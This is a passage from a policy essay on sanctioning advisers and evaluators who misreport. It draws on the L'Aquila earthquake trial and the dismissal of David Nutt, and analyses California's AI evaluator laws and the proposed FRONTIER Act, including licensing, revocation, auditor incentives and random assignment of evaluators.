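For an excluded expert, work for a developer is probably the most attractive alternative and the hardest to monitor. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a published evaluation has a reason to avoid anyone with a proven false report. It has less reason to care about the record of someone who designs tests internally, even if a regulator later reads the results. A government could put the burden on the firm, as FINRA did, for example by requiring developers to disclose whether an excluded person worked on the tests they submit. Developers would then have a reason to ask about exclusions before hiring.

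Courts are probably the hardest place for a dishonest expert to keep working, because lawyers for the other side can demand the underlying data, question the expert under oath and bring up the exclusion. But many cases settle before that happens, and a settlement may keep the expert's report confidential.

Think tanks and the media check less, but other experts can object to a public claim, which they cannot do with a confidential report to a panel. An excluded expert may become more prominent by presenting the exclusion as punishment for an unpopular opinion. If the government has not published its evidence, journalists will find it hard to tell whether that is true.

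Barred experts may be easiest to keep out of advisory work for other governments, because there are few leading AI experts and officials in different countries often know the same people. But word of mouth can spread a false accusation as easily as a proven one, and an expert who never hears the accusation can't answer it.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

The displacement rate of about half can't be applied to AI advisers. There are hundreds of thousands of brokers, and their customers are mostly members of the public who never look at BrokerCheck, whereas employers of AI experts are better informed. Egan and colleagues argue that dishonest firms survive because customers can't tell them apart from honest ones. That explanation would apply to AI only where the person relying on the result doesn't know who produced it. This suggests that an excluded AI expert would find fewer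 openings than an excluded broker.

Other differences, however, suggest that displacement could be a bigger problem among AI experts. Cheated investors lose money and can complain to FINRA or bring a cheap arbitration claim, so a bad broker tends to accumulate a record. A government that receives a false test result may see no loss for years, if ever. Brokers also need a sponsoring firm, which FINRA can punish for failing to supervise them, whereas many AI experts work for themselves or hold several part-time posts. One AI adviser can influence rules for a whole country, so even a low displacement rate could cause serious harm.

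Exclusion also affects the two groups differently. A barred broker loses the legal right to do a job, while an academic who leaves an AI panel keeps their university post and can publish the same claims the next day. Advising the government was a small part of that academic's work, and most of their opportunities to misreport were already elsewhere.

The researchers who studied brokers had a unique number for each person and a public list of offences. No such numbers or list exist for AI advisers, so a government that excluded some of them could not find out where they went, which was the first step of the finance studies.

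## Advisers punished over disputed advice: L'Aquila and David Nutt

Governments and courts have also punished expert advisers who had not falsified anything. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for reassuring the residents of L'Aquila shortly before an earthquake. In 2009 a British minister dismissed his chief drugs adviser, David Nutt, for criticising government policy. A loosely written rule against misleading advice could apply to advisers like these as easily as to someone who invents a test result.

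### A meeting to calm L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, since late 2008, and more than 100 hit the area in March 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, added to the alarm by predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that mainstream scientists do not accept. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. An earthquake of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

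*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses the trial documents to reconstruct what happened next. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Department of Civil Protection, phoned a regional councillor, Daniela Stati, to complain about the announcement. He told her he was sending members of the Major Risks Committee, the state's main scientific body on disasters, to a meeting in L'Aquila. He called the meeting a "media move" to calm people and predicted the scientists would say that many small tremors release energy and so prevent a big earthquake.

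The meeting on 31 March lasted an hour. Six scientists and engineers attended, along with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the committee's deputy president, said that the tremors could not be used to predict anything, but that a big earthquake would come to L'Aquila sooner or later and the only defence was stronger buildings. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

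Before the meeting, De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that there was no danger, that scientists kept telling him the steady release of energy was favourable, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Local and national media broadcast this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

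### The charge and three rulings

Prosecutors charged the six scientists and De Bernardinis with manslaughter and negligent injury. The charge, reproduced in the judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila, was that they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. It named 37 of the dead and five injured people who, prosecutors said, had stayed indoors solely because of this. Prosecutors did not accuse the defendants of failing to predict the earthquake. They held all seven responsible for both the remarks made at the meeting and those De Bernardinis made in his interview.

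On 22 October 2012, after 31 hearings, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison. Prosecutors had requested four, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. Billi blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. He also banned them from public office (l'Unità, 2013).

The appeal court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that Billi had attributed the statements made at the meeting to everyone present, while the appeal judges examined each person's words separately. They found that the scientists' assessment was correct by the standards of the time. The law required the civil protection system to forecast and prevent risks, but did not specify how a scientist should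 assess an earthquake. Informing the public was also the department's job, not the scientists'.

De Bernardinis was not an expert in seismology, and he had spoken about it before hearing from the experts. The energy theory was wrong, and he did not correct himself at the press conference. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014), the judges cleared him over 16 deaths but convicted him over 13.

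Italy's Supreme Court rejected every appeal on 20 November 2015. The ruling made the acquittals final, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* by INGV, the national geophysics institute where two of the defendants worked. It also left De Bernardinis's conviction in place (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). A court acquitted Bertolaso the following year, although the prosecution had asked for three years in prison (AGI (2016)). The only final conviction was therefore that of De Bernardinis, a senior official rather than an outside adviser.

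### Whether reassurance cost lives

Crispi sets out the prosecution's serious argument about cause and effect. Families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong shock in case a worse one followed. On the night of 5 April, shocks of about magnitude 4 came at 22:48 and 00:39, but many people stayed indoors. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis had told residents the tremors would not get stronger, and that these two seemed to prove him right because they were no stronger than the one on 30 March.

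The courts tested this argument separately for each victim. They asked whether the victim had found the message reassuring, whether it was the reason the victim stayed indoors, and whether the victim would otherwise still have been outside at 3:32, almost three hours after the second shock. Billi relied on an anthropologist's theory of how official messages affect behaviour, and treated it as a scientific law. The appeal judges rejected the theory as untestable. They relied instead on testimony about each victim's habits and on the common experience that people tend to follow official advice backed by science.

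Many scientists abroad thought the court had punished their colleagues for not predicting an earthquake. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012), a commentary on the first verdict, calls this view misguided, because even the prosecutor began by saying that nobody could predict an earthquake. The real issue was the duty to communicate clearly. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were right, but told *Physics World* that scientists had to take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

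Imperiale and Vanclay are harsher, concluding that the meeting was a political stunt. They report that Barberi and another scientist, Mauro Dolce, phoned Bertolaso afterward to say that it had gone "as instructed". The calls cast serious doubt on the scientists' independence, but they do not show that anything the scientists said about earthquakes was false.

The hardest part of the case was that a true statement can still mislead by omission. Suppose tremors raise the chance of a major earthquake in the coming week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. It is then true that a major earthquake is unlikely and that the danger is a hundred times greater than usual. An expert who mentions only the first fact may be hiding something, or may honestly think the second too uncertain to publish. A judge who knows that the earthquake happened will find it hard to believe the innocent explanation.

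Crispi objects that Billi appointed no independent experts to establish what seismologists could have known, and that the appeal judges treated an earthquake nobody could rule out as one De Bernardinis should have foreseen. Crispi adds that nobody can know what the victims would have done if De Bernardinis had waited for the scientists and then repeated their view. Crispi also argues that viewers should not have taken De Bernardinis's words as the committee's, because he said he was speaking as an official and not as a scientist. This objection is weak, because he told the same interviewer that the scientific community agreed with him.

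### Advice after the first verdict

Four senior experts quit the day after the verdict, according to Associated Press' *Italy disaster experts quit over quake trial* (2012). They included Luciano Maiani, a physicist and former head of CERN who chaired the Major Risks Committee. "This is the end of scientists giving consultations to the state," he said, according to Radio New Zealand's *Italy disaster body head quits over ruling*. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the Department of Civil Protection warned of total paralysis because no scientist would agree to serve on the committee.

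The committee suspended its resignation within two weeks of the verdict, after the environment minister had said he hoped judges would overturn the convictions (PreventionWeb, *Italian scientists suspend resignation over quake ruling*). Maiani said the decision followed a letter in which the prime minister's office was cautiously open to new rules protecting the committee when it gave opinions on very controversial questions (Blitz Quotidiano).

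De Bernardinis also offered to resign as head of the state's environmental research institute. The minister refused, according to the record of a hearing at the Camera dei Deputati (2012), the lower house of Italy's Parliament. He therefore kept a public post while he appealed, although a court had just banned him from public office.

This is good evidence that a sanction can make advisers withdraw, at least briefly, and that they may want legal protection before they return. The evidence that it makes them more cautious in the long run is much weaker. No study appears to have compared the wording of the committee's opinions before and after the trial, or to have counted the scientists who declined to join. The people who predicted paralysis wanted the verdict overturned. Willy Aspinall, a natural hazards specialist at the University of Bristol, made a milder prediction in *L'Aquila verdict*.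 He expected the case to influence whether scientists would help with natural hazards abroad, and thought it might affect their willingness to advise governments at home.

*Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*, a commentary on a US congressional hearing about the government's former infectious disease adviser, Anthony Fauci, similarly warns that the best experts will stop joining committees if politicians later treat their decisions as evidence of crime. It notes that Anders Tegnell in Sweden and Christian Drosten in Germany faced intense criticism over their pandemic advice, but no public accusations of crime. Comparing recruitment in the three countries could test the prediction, but the commentary does not do this.

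After L'Aquila, cautious experts could also issue too many warnings, since the defendants were tried for reassuring people. Let *q* be the chance of a disaster, *R* the expert's loss if they reassure the public and it happens, and *A* their loss if they raise a false alarm. An expert who cares only about these losses will issue a warning when *qR* > (1 − *q*)*A*, or equivalently when *q* > *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the two losses are equal, the expert warns when the chance is above 50%. If the threat of prison makes *R* 2,000 times as large as *A*, that threshold falls to about 0.05%. In the earlier example, where the chance was 1 in 1,000, the expert would tell people to leave their homes and would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, and people would probably stop listening after enough false alarms.

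### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology at Imperial College London, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which by law advises British ministers on drugs. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against the council's advice. On 30 October the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying that Nutt could not be a government adviser and also campaign against government policy. Johnson did not base the dismissal on any claim that Nutt had falsified data.

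Five other members of the council resigned in protest, according to a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Science Advisers Given Right To Dissent*. The science minister, Lord Drayson, criticised Johnson for not consulting him first. Research Professional News reported that scientists had warned the decision could discourage academics from working for the government. Similar predictions followed in Italy three years later.

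Johnson's position had some basis. Ministers may have reasons for a drug law other than measured harm, and they answer to voters for it. The chair's title also gives an adviser's public criticism extra weight. But Johnson could have replied to the lecture, or asked Nutt to make clear that he was speaking as an academic. Instead, he dismissed Nutt and lost a specialist whose findings he had not shown to be wrong, and five more people left with him.

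After his exclusion, Nutt launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, later renamed Drug Science, in January 2010 with money from Toby Jackson, a hedge fund manager. That November, Nutt and two colleagues published a ranking of 20 drugs in *The Lancet* that rated alcohol the most harmful overall. Other researchers were able to dispute the ranking's weights because the method was public.

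In the deterrence condition, Nutt's outside option *W* was high because he kept his university post and found a private funder. Losing his advisory role therefore did little to reduce his ability to speak. An adviser excluded for inventing results might also find a university and a donor, but counting Nutt's later publications as displaced misreporting would confuse dissent with fraud.

### The principles of 2010

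Scientists responded to David Nutt's dismissal by drawing up their own rules. Times Higher Education's *Scientific advisers demand fresh start with Government* reported that 28 prominent scientists had endorsed them within about a week. One rule, according to a news report copied by News Sniffer, was that advisers should not be dismissed for disagreeing with policy.

According to Times Higher Education's *Principled stand*, the government's first draft dropped a guarantee that proper academic activity would not lead to sanction or dismissal, and dropped the freedom to repeat rejected advice in public. It added vaguer language about trust and respect.

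The final *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), which the government published on 24 March, restored some of what the draft had lost. Advisers are free to publish their research, talk to the media and make their advice public even when it seems inconsistent with policy, subject to normal confidentiality. They should say in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not criticise or reject advice before its publication, and should explain decisions that go against it. But the principles also require that "government and its scientific advisers should not act to undermine mutual trust". In *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, Corbyn (2010) read this as a condition for advisers to keep their jobs.

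If these principles had existed in 2009, Nutt could have cited his right to speak and Johnson could have cited mutual trust, and the principles don't settle which takes precedence. Disputes go to the department's chief scientific adviser and then, if serious, to the government's chief scientific adviser, both of whom work for the government. A dismissed adviser has no right of appeal. The Campaign for Science & Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) had asked the government to review its code for advisory committees with dismissals in mind. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) called for adding the principles to the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers.

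### Separating falsity from disagreement

A decision to sanction an adviser for misleading advice should start from a particular statement, not from an overall impression or the harm that followed. The first question is whether the statement was false on the evidence available at the time, or whether the adviser left out a result that would have changed a competent reader's conclusion. If well-informed experts could reasonably defend the statement or omission, it is dissent. The adviser's state of mind matters only if they could not.

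| Statement | False on the evidence of the time? | State of mind | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| L'Aquila scientists: the tremors were unlikely to get stronger | No, according to the appeal court | Does not arise | None |
| De Bernardinis: there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy | Yes, according to the appeal court | Negligent, with no finding that he knew it was false | Public correction, with exclusion only if someone proved recklessness |
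| Nutt: alcohol did more harm than ecstasy | No, though experts disagreed about how to compare harms | Does not arise | None |

De Bernardinis is the borderline case. Carelessness alone is not misreporting, but he told viewers what scientists thought before the meeting where he was to hear their views. If he knew he had no basis for the claim, he was reckless. The courts did not have to decide whether he knew, because negligence is enough for manslaughter in Italy.

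This test would excuse some conduct that deserves criticism. A committee that lets a politician use its name for a message decided in advance fails in its duty to be independent, even if each of its statements is true. The better remedy is to publish the committee's advice in full and let members correct officials who misquote it, because excluding members for the impression an official gave would punish them for someone else's words.

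### Safeguards against political use

Both countries had written rules, but the rules did not settle either dispute. The appeal court criticised Billi for working out after the earthquake what the rule should have been. Britain already had a code of practice for its scientific advisory committees, but Nutt still lost his post because a minister judged his public criticism incompatible with his role. A usable standard would define misreporting, rule out exclusion for disagreeing with policy, and assign responsibility for informing the public. That responsibility was unclear in L'Aquila, and three days after the verdict, a speaker at a hearing of the Camera dei Deputati (2012) described the relationship between the committee and the civil protection system as a separate problem.

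Someone independent should also establish the facts before anyone chooses a penalty. Scientists from the same field, with no stake in the policy, could assess whether a statement was defensible on the evidence available when the adviser made it. Using that evidence would reduce the temptation to judge by the outcome. An accident involving an AI model, for example, would not prove that its evaluator had lied.

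The six scientists served none of their sentences before an appeal court cleared them, because Italian courts generally do not enforce a sentence until appeals are over. Nutt lost his post at once and had nowhere to appeal. But waiting for appeals could let a dishonest adviser go on giving advice for years, and the Italian case ended more than six and a half years after the earthquake. A fair compromise would be to keep an accused adviser off the disputed subject for a few months while a panel decides, without removing them from the committee.

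The minister who receives the advice should not be both accuser and judge, as Johnson was. But separating these roles is not enough. In Italy the prosecutors were independent of the government, yet the first court convicted people whom two higher courts cleared. The trial took place in the city that had lost the 309 people, so local grief and anger may have influenced the verdict. A body that decides whether to exclude an adviser would need to be independent of any public campaign against the adviser as well as of the minister.

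The decision should also be published, along with the disputed statement and the evidence against it, so that a later employer can distinguish someone like Nutt from someone who invented a result.

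## Licences for AI evaluators in California and the FRONTIER Act

David Nutt kept his university job when he lost his advisory post. An evaluator that depends on fees for testing AI models has much more to lose, and American lawmakers have started to use that as leverage. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that let the state revoke an evaluator's official status for bad work. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal licences that the government could revoke. Under all three, evaluators could still take fees from the developers whose models they test.

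### Designated evaluators in California

The first law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert evaluators as "independent verification organisations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for applicants. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can apply. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the parties they assess. Evaluators may charge those parties market rates but may not accept terms that tie payment to the result.

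The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider six grounds. One is "material misrepresentations" in audit reports, which the EU panel's dismissal clauses don't mention. This ground doesn't require that the evaluator knew the statement was false, so it could cover an honest error unless the agency adds a test for state of mind.

Losing the designation might not hurt an evaluator much, because developers don't have to hire a designated one and the law gives them only a modest reason to. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the original bill gave developers immunity from civil suits over harm from a model that a private body had certified. Immunity would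 have made certifier status very valuable, but it would also have made developers value a false certificate highly.

### California's registry

From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the same agency. Covered audits assess the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measured how often a model escaped a test environment might not have to register.

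Registration doesn't involve an exam or a minimum qualification. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), evaluators pay an annual fee, list any certifications, and describe their standards and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They then have to follow several rules:

- They may not audit a developer if they have a tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
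- They may not audit their own work, or assign someone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Their reports must disclose gaps in the evidence or access they had, and they must sign a statement that they followed the law.
- They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

The record-keeping rule could matter most for proving misreporting. An evaluator who counted four escapes but reported none would have to keep records showing four, forge them, or break the law by destroying them.

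Evaluators must use "independent, objective, and impartial professional judgment" when they report findings. Inventing a result would clearly breach that duty, though no clause mentions false results by name. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and any violation is a ground for removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general. Licensed accountants who violate the law are referred to the state's accountancy board instead.

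AB 1405 sets no fines. It also requires the agency to give an evaluator written notice and a reasonable opportunity "to cure or contest" the removal. A chance to cure is fair to someone who made an honest error or forgot to update a form. But if an evaluator who lied can keep its place by correcting the report, it risks little more than having to make that correction. The agency can settle in its regulations whether the chance to cure covers lying.

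In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 evaluators registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year on average. Large accounting firms could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not, and having fewer evaluators would make it harder to remove any of them from the registry.

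According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom also asked a group of experts to make recommendations in November 2026 on two questions that the laws leave open: whether California should require evaluators to be embedded in companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Standards would make it easier to prove that a report was false, because investigators could compare the evaluator's work with them.

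### Federal licences in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her. The new version still relies on independent verification organisations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has not passed either version, and the details below come from the July text.

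The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "very large" developers to retain a licensed evaluator to continuously assess how they manage catastrophic risk. These developers have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, would need only an annual compliance audit by an outside party that need not be licensed.

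A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences. Applicants would submit a plan setting out their tests, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Evaluators would also have to report their sources of funding and audit their staff's ties. Developers would presumably pay the evaluators they retain, though the text doesn't specify this.

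The evaluator would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not see it first and ask for changes. A senior person at the evaluator would have to certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill would also bar evaluators from knowingly making "a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report. This prohibition is close to the definition of misreporting used here, but it does not cover recklessness.

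An evaluator that failed to meet its obligations would lose its licence, because the under secretary must write regulations that include this failure among the findings that require revocation. The EU, by contrast, may keep a panel member who has broken its rules. The bill sets no fine for evaluators, although it fines developers up to $1 million for each day of a violation. An evaluator that knowingly lied to the Commerce Department could still face prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government.

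| | California designation | California registry | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Not law |
| Who needs the status | Nobody | Anyone who sells covered audits | Evaluators of very large developers |
| Rule that covers a false report | Material misrepresentation is a ground to consider | Duty of objective judgment | Ban on knowing misrepresentation |
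| Fine for the evaluator | None | None | None |
| Rule on where staff of a removed evaluator may work | None | None | None |

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October 2026, would not require evaluators to hold a licence. Without licences, small evaluators could enter the market more easily, and the Commerce Department would have no power to decide who may test models. But a dishonest evaluator would lose only the clients who learned of the dishonesty and objected to it.

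Evaluators may be at work well before any of these licences exist. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Revocation for honest mistakes

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's safety standard. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of regulation, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the state law.

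Judging evaluators by results gives them a reason to work hard without requiring anyone to prove that they lied, but it also punishes them for bad luck. If a model escapes its test environment 5% of the time, an honest evaluator who runs twenty trials has about a 36% chance of seeing no escapes. The Italian judge who convicted the L'Aquila scientists also assessed their advice after the earthquake had happened.

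Penalising evaluators for bad luck also weakens their incentive to be honest, as does any sanction that can punish honest mistakes. Evaluators could protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness with a suggested remedy. Regulators would then have the tedious job of finding the serious warnings among the defensive ones.

The bill's safety standard is also hard to apply. A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about that. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods for modelling AI risk. A count of escapes could be proved false, but an overall verdict that a model is safe enough would usually be an opinion. An under secretary who disliked the verdict could revoke the evaluator's licence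 without accusing the evaluator of lying. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocations, which would be a useful check if their members were independent of the department.

### The price of an unfavourable report

Licences increase *V*, the value of the role, in the deterrence condition *g* < *p*(*V* − *W*). Suppose a federal licence is worth 100 to an evaluator who could earn only 10 from other work without it. If the gain from lying is 20, a chance of revocation above 22% is enough to deter the evaluator. For an excluded adviser with an outlet worth 60, the chance of exclusion had to exceed 50%.

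But when the client chooses the evaluator, the evaluator can gain from lying even if nobody offers a bribe. If one developer provides half of an evaluator's business and would switch evaluators 40% of the time after an unfavourable report, honesty costs the evaluator 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average. If the developer is its only client, honesty costs 40, and the chance of revocation has to exceed 44% to deter lying. Few companies are likely to meet the bill's threshold for very large developers, so most licensed evaluators would depend heavily on one or two clients.

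Evaluators already seem to feel pressure to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but it is what we would expect given evaluators' incentives. The pressure probably leads to softer reports, which are much harder to punish than invented numbers.

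The chance of revocation is probably well below 22%. If the Commerce Department noticed 30% of false reports, proved half of those and revoked the licence in half of the proven cases, *p* would be 7.5% and the expected loss 6.75. The new office may lack the means to do even this much. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July text assigns a long list of rules to an under secretary but does little to set up the office that would write and enforce them.

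The department would also hesitate to revoke a licence, its only sanction. If there were four licensed evaluators of equal size and one lost its licence, the other three would each have to do a third more work. Developers that had hired the struck-off evaluator would be out of compliance until they found a replacement. A fine would avoid this problem. In the same example, the department proves 15% of false reports, so a fine of 60 in every proven case would mean an expected loss of 9. That is more than the expected loss from revocation, although the fine is a third smaller than the cost of losing the licence.

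### What happened to auditors of company accounts

Companies have long chosen and paid the auditors who check their accounts, and American regulators have long been able to bar auditors from practice. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron by destroying documents. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm's roughly 28,000 American employees had lost their jobs.

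The same year, KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, admitted to helping wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue criminal charges if it paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring. A conviction might have left only three firms able to audit the biggest companies, and many commentators thought this had helped KPMG. Regulators have been less hesitant with small firms. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, after finding that it had faked compliance with auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 company filings. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, and many other small firms could take over its clients. In its early years, a market of licensed AI evaluators would look more like the big firms' market, with few firms able to take over the clients of one that was barred.

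Evidence is mixed on whether companies get more favourable opinions by choosing their auditors. In a 2000 study of British companies, Clive Lennox estimated what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. He concluded that companies successfully shop for opinions. But in a 2002 study of financially distressed American companies, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned higher fees from a client were no less likely to warn that it might fail. They thought auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and damage to their own reputations.

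That explanation counts against the FRONTIER Act, because the July text would remove most of the threat of lawsuits. Licensed evaluators would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. The immunity has a reasonable purpose, since few organisations would risk testing a dangerous model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill could have protected honest evaluators while leaving reckless ones liable.

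Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared AI audits with bond ratings in an interview with Jefferson Public Radio. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. The comparison is apt in one respect, because bond buyers relied on agencies they had not chosen, as a government does when the developer chooses its evaluator.

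### Where the staff of a struck-off evaluator could go

The California laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all sanction the evaluating organisation. If California removed a firm from its registry, the person who had falsified the firm's results could immediately take a job at another registered firm. The new employer couldn't use the registry to find out where the person had worked, because firms don't have to list their staff. AB 1405 doesn't say how long a removal lasts, or whether the owners can register again under a new company name.

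Earlier drafts of AB 1405 banned evaluators from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final text bans this only while they are working on the audit, so an evaluator could write a favourable report in the hope of being hired by the developer afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act might exclude some people with a proven false report, because applicants for a licence must describe the qualifications of the staff they plan to use. The under secretary could refuse a plan that depended on such a person, but the bill doesn't require applicants to disclose the false report in the plan. A firm that had lost its licence could still do a developer's annual compliance audit, as long as the developer could show that the firm was competent. The firm might also work as a subcontractor for a licensed evaluator, since the bill doesn't clearly require subcontractors to hold a licence.

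Barred brokers who sold insurance found a similar gap, but the law on company audits has closed it for accountants. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, the audit regulator can bar individual accountants as well as firms. A barred accountant may not work for any registered audit firm without permission, and a firm that hires one breaks the law if it should have known of the bar. The regulator can also keep the person out of accounting and finance jobs at listed companies. Under an equivalent rule for AI, people who had knowingly or recklessly reported false results could not work on audits or prepare safety reports at a developer. The rule should not ban them from all AI work, which would be far harsher than the offence deserves.

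Sarbanes-Oxley also requires proof of fault, which the FRONTIER Act does not. The audit regulator can revoke a firm's registration only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or for repeated negligence.

### Random assignment and repeat tests

A low chance of revocation would matter less if evaluators didn't depend on the goodwill of the developers they test. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluations, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A regulator could then assign evaluators at random. In the earlier example, an honest report cost the evaluator 20 because the client might leave. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund removes that cost, so even an expected loss of 6.75 would deter misreporting unless the evaluator had some other reason to lie.

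The best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. State rules required the factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

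The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for smoke than for an AI model. Still, the effect was impressively large and didn't require taking away anyone's licence.

The FRONTIER Act already contains part of this design, since it would let the under secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an evaluator's findings. If the office did this for a random fifth of all reports, evaluators would know that any report might be checked, and the results would give the first real estimate of how often evaluators misreport. The new evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep old versions available.

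Developers have some fair objections to random assignment. They would have to open their most valuable secrets to an organisation they hadn't chosen and couldn't dismiss. An evaluator who specialises in cyberattacks might be assigned a model whose main danger is biological. A regulator could draw only from evaluators qualified for each type of risk, but there are so few in each field that the draw would hardly be random. Evaluators might also learn less if companies treated them as inspectors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show.

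Some safety advocates would object that choosing private evaluators more fairly is still too weak. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants compulsory government reviews before release and argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, criticised the July text of the FRONTIER Act for leaving the first decision to release a risky model with its developer. Random assignment of evaluators would still leave that decision with the developer. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, proposes testing by government staff. This would remove the paying client, but the staff would answer to a government that might have its own reasons to prefer a particular result.

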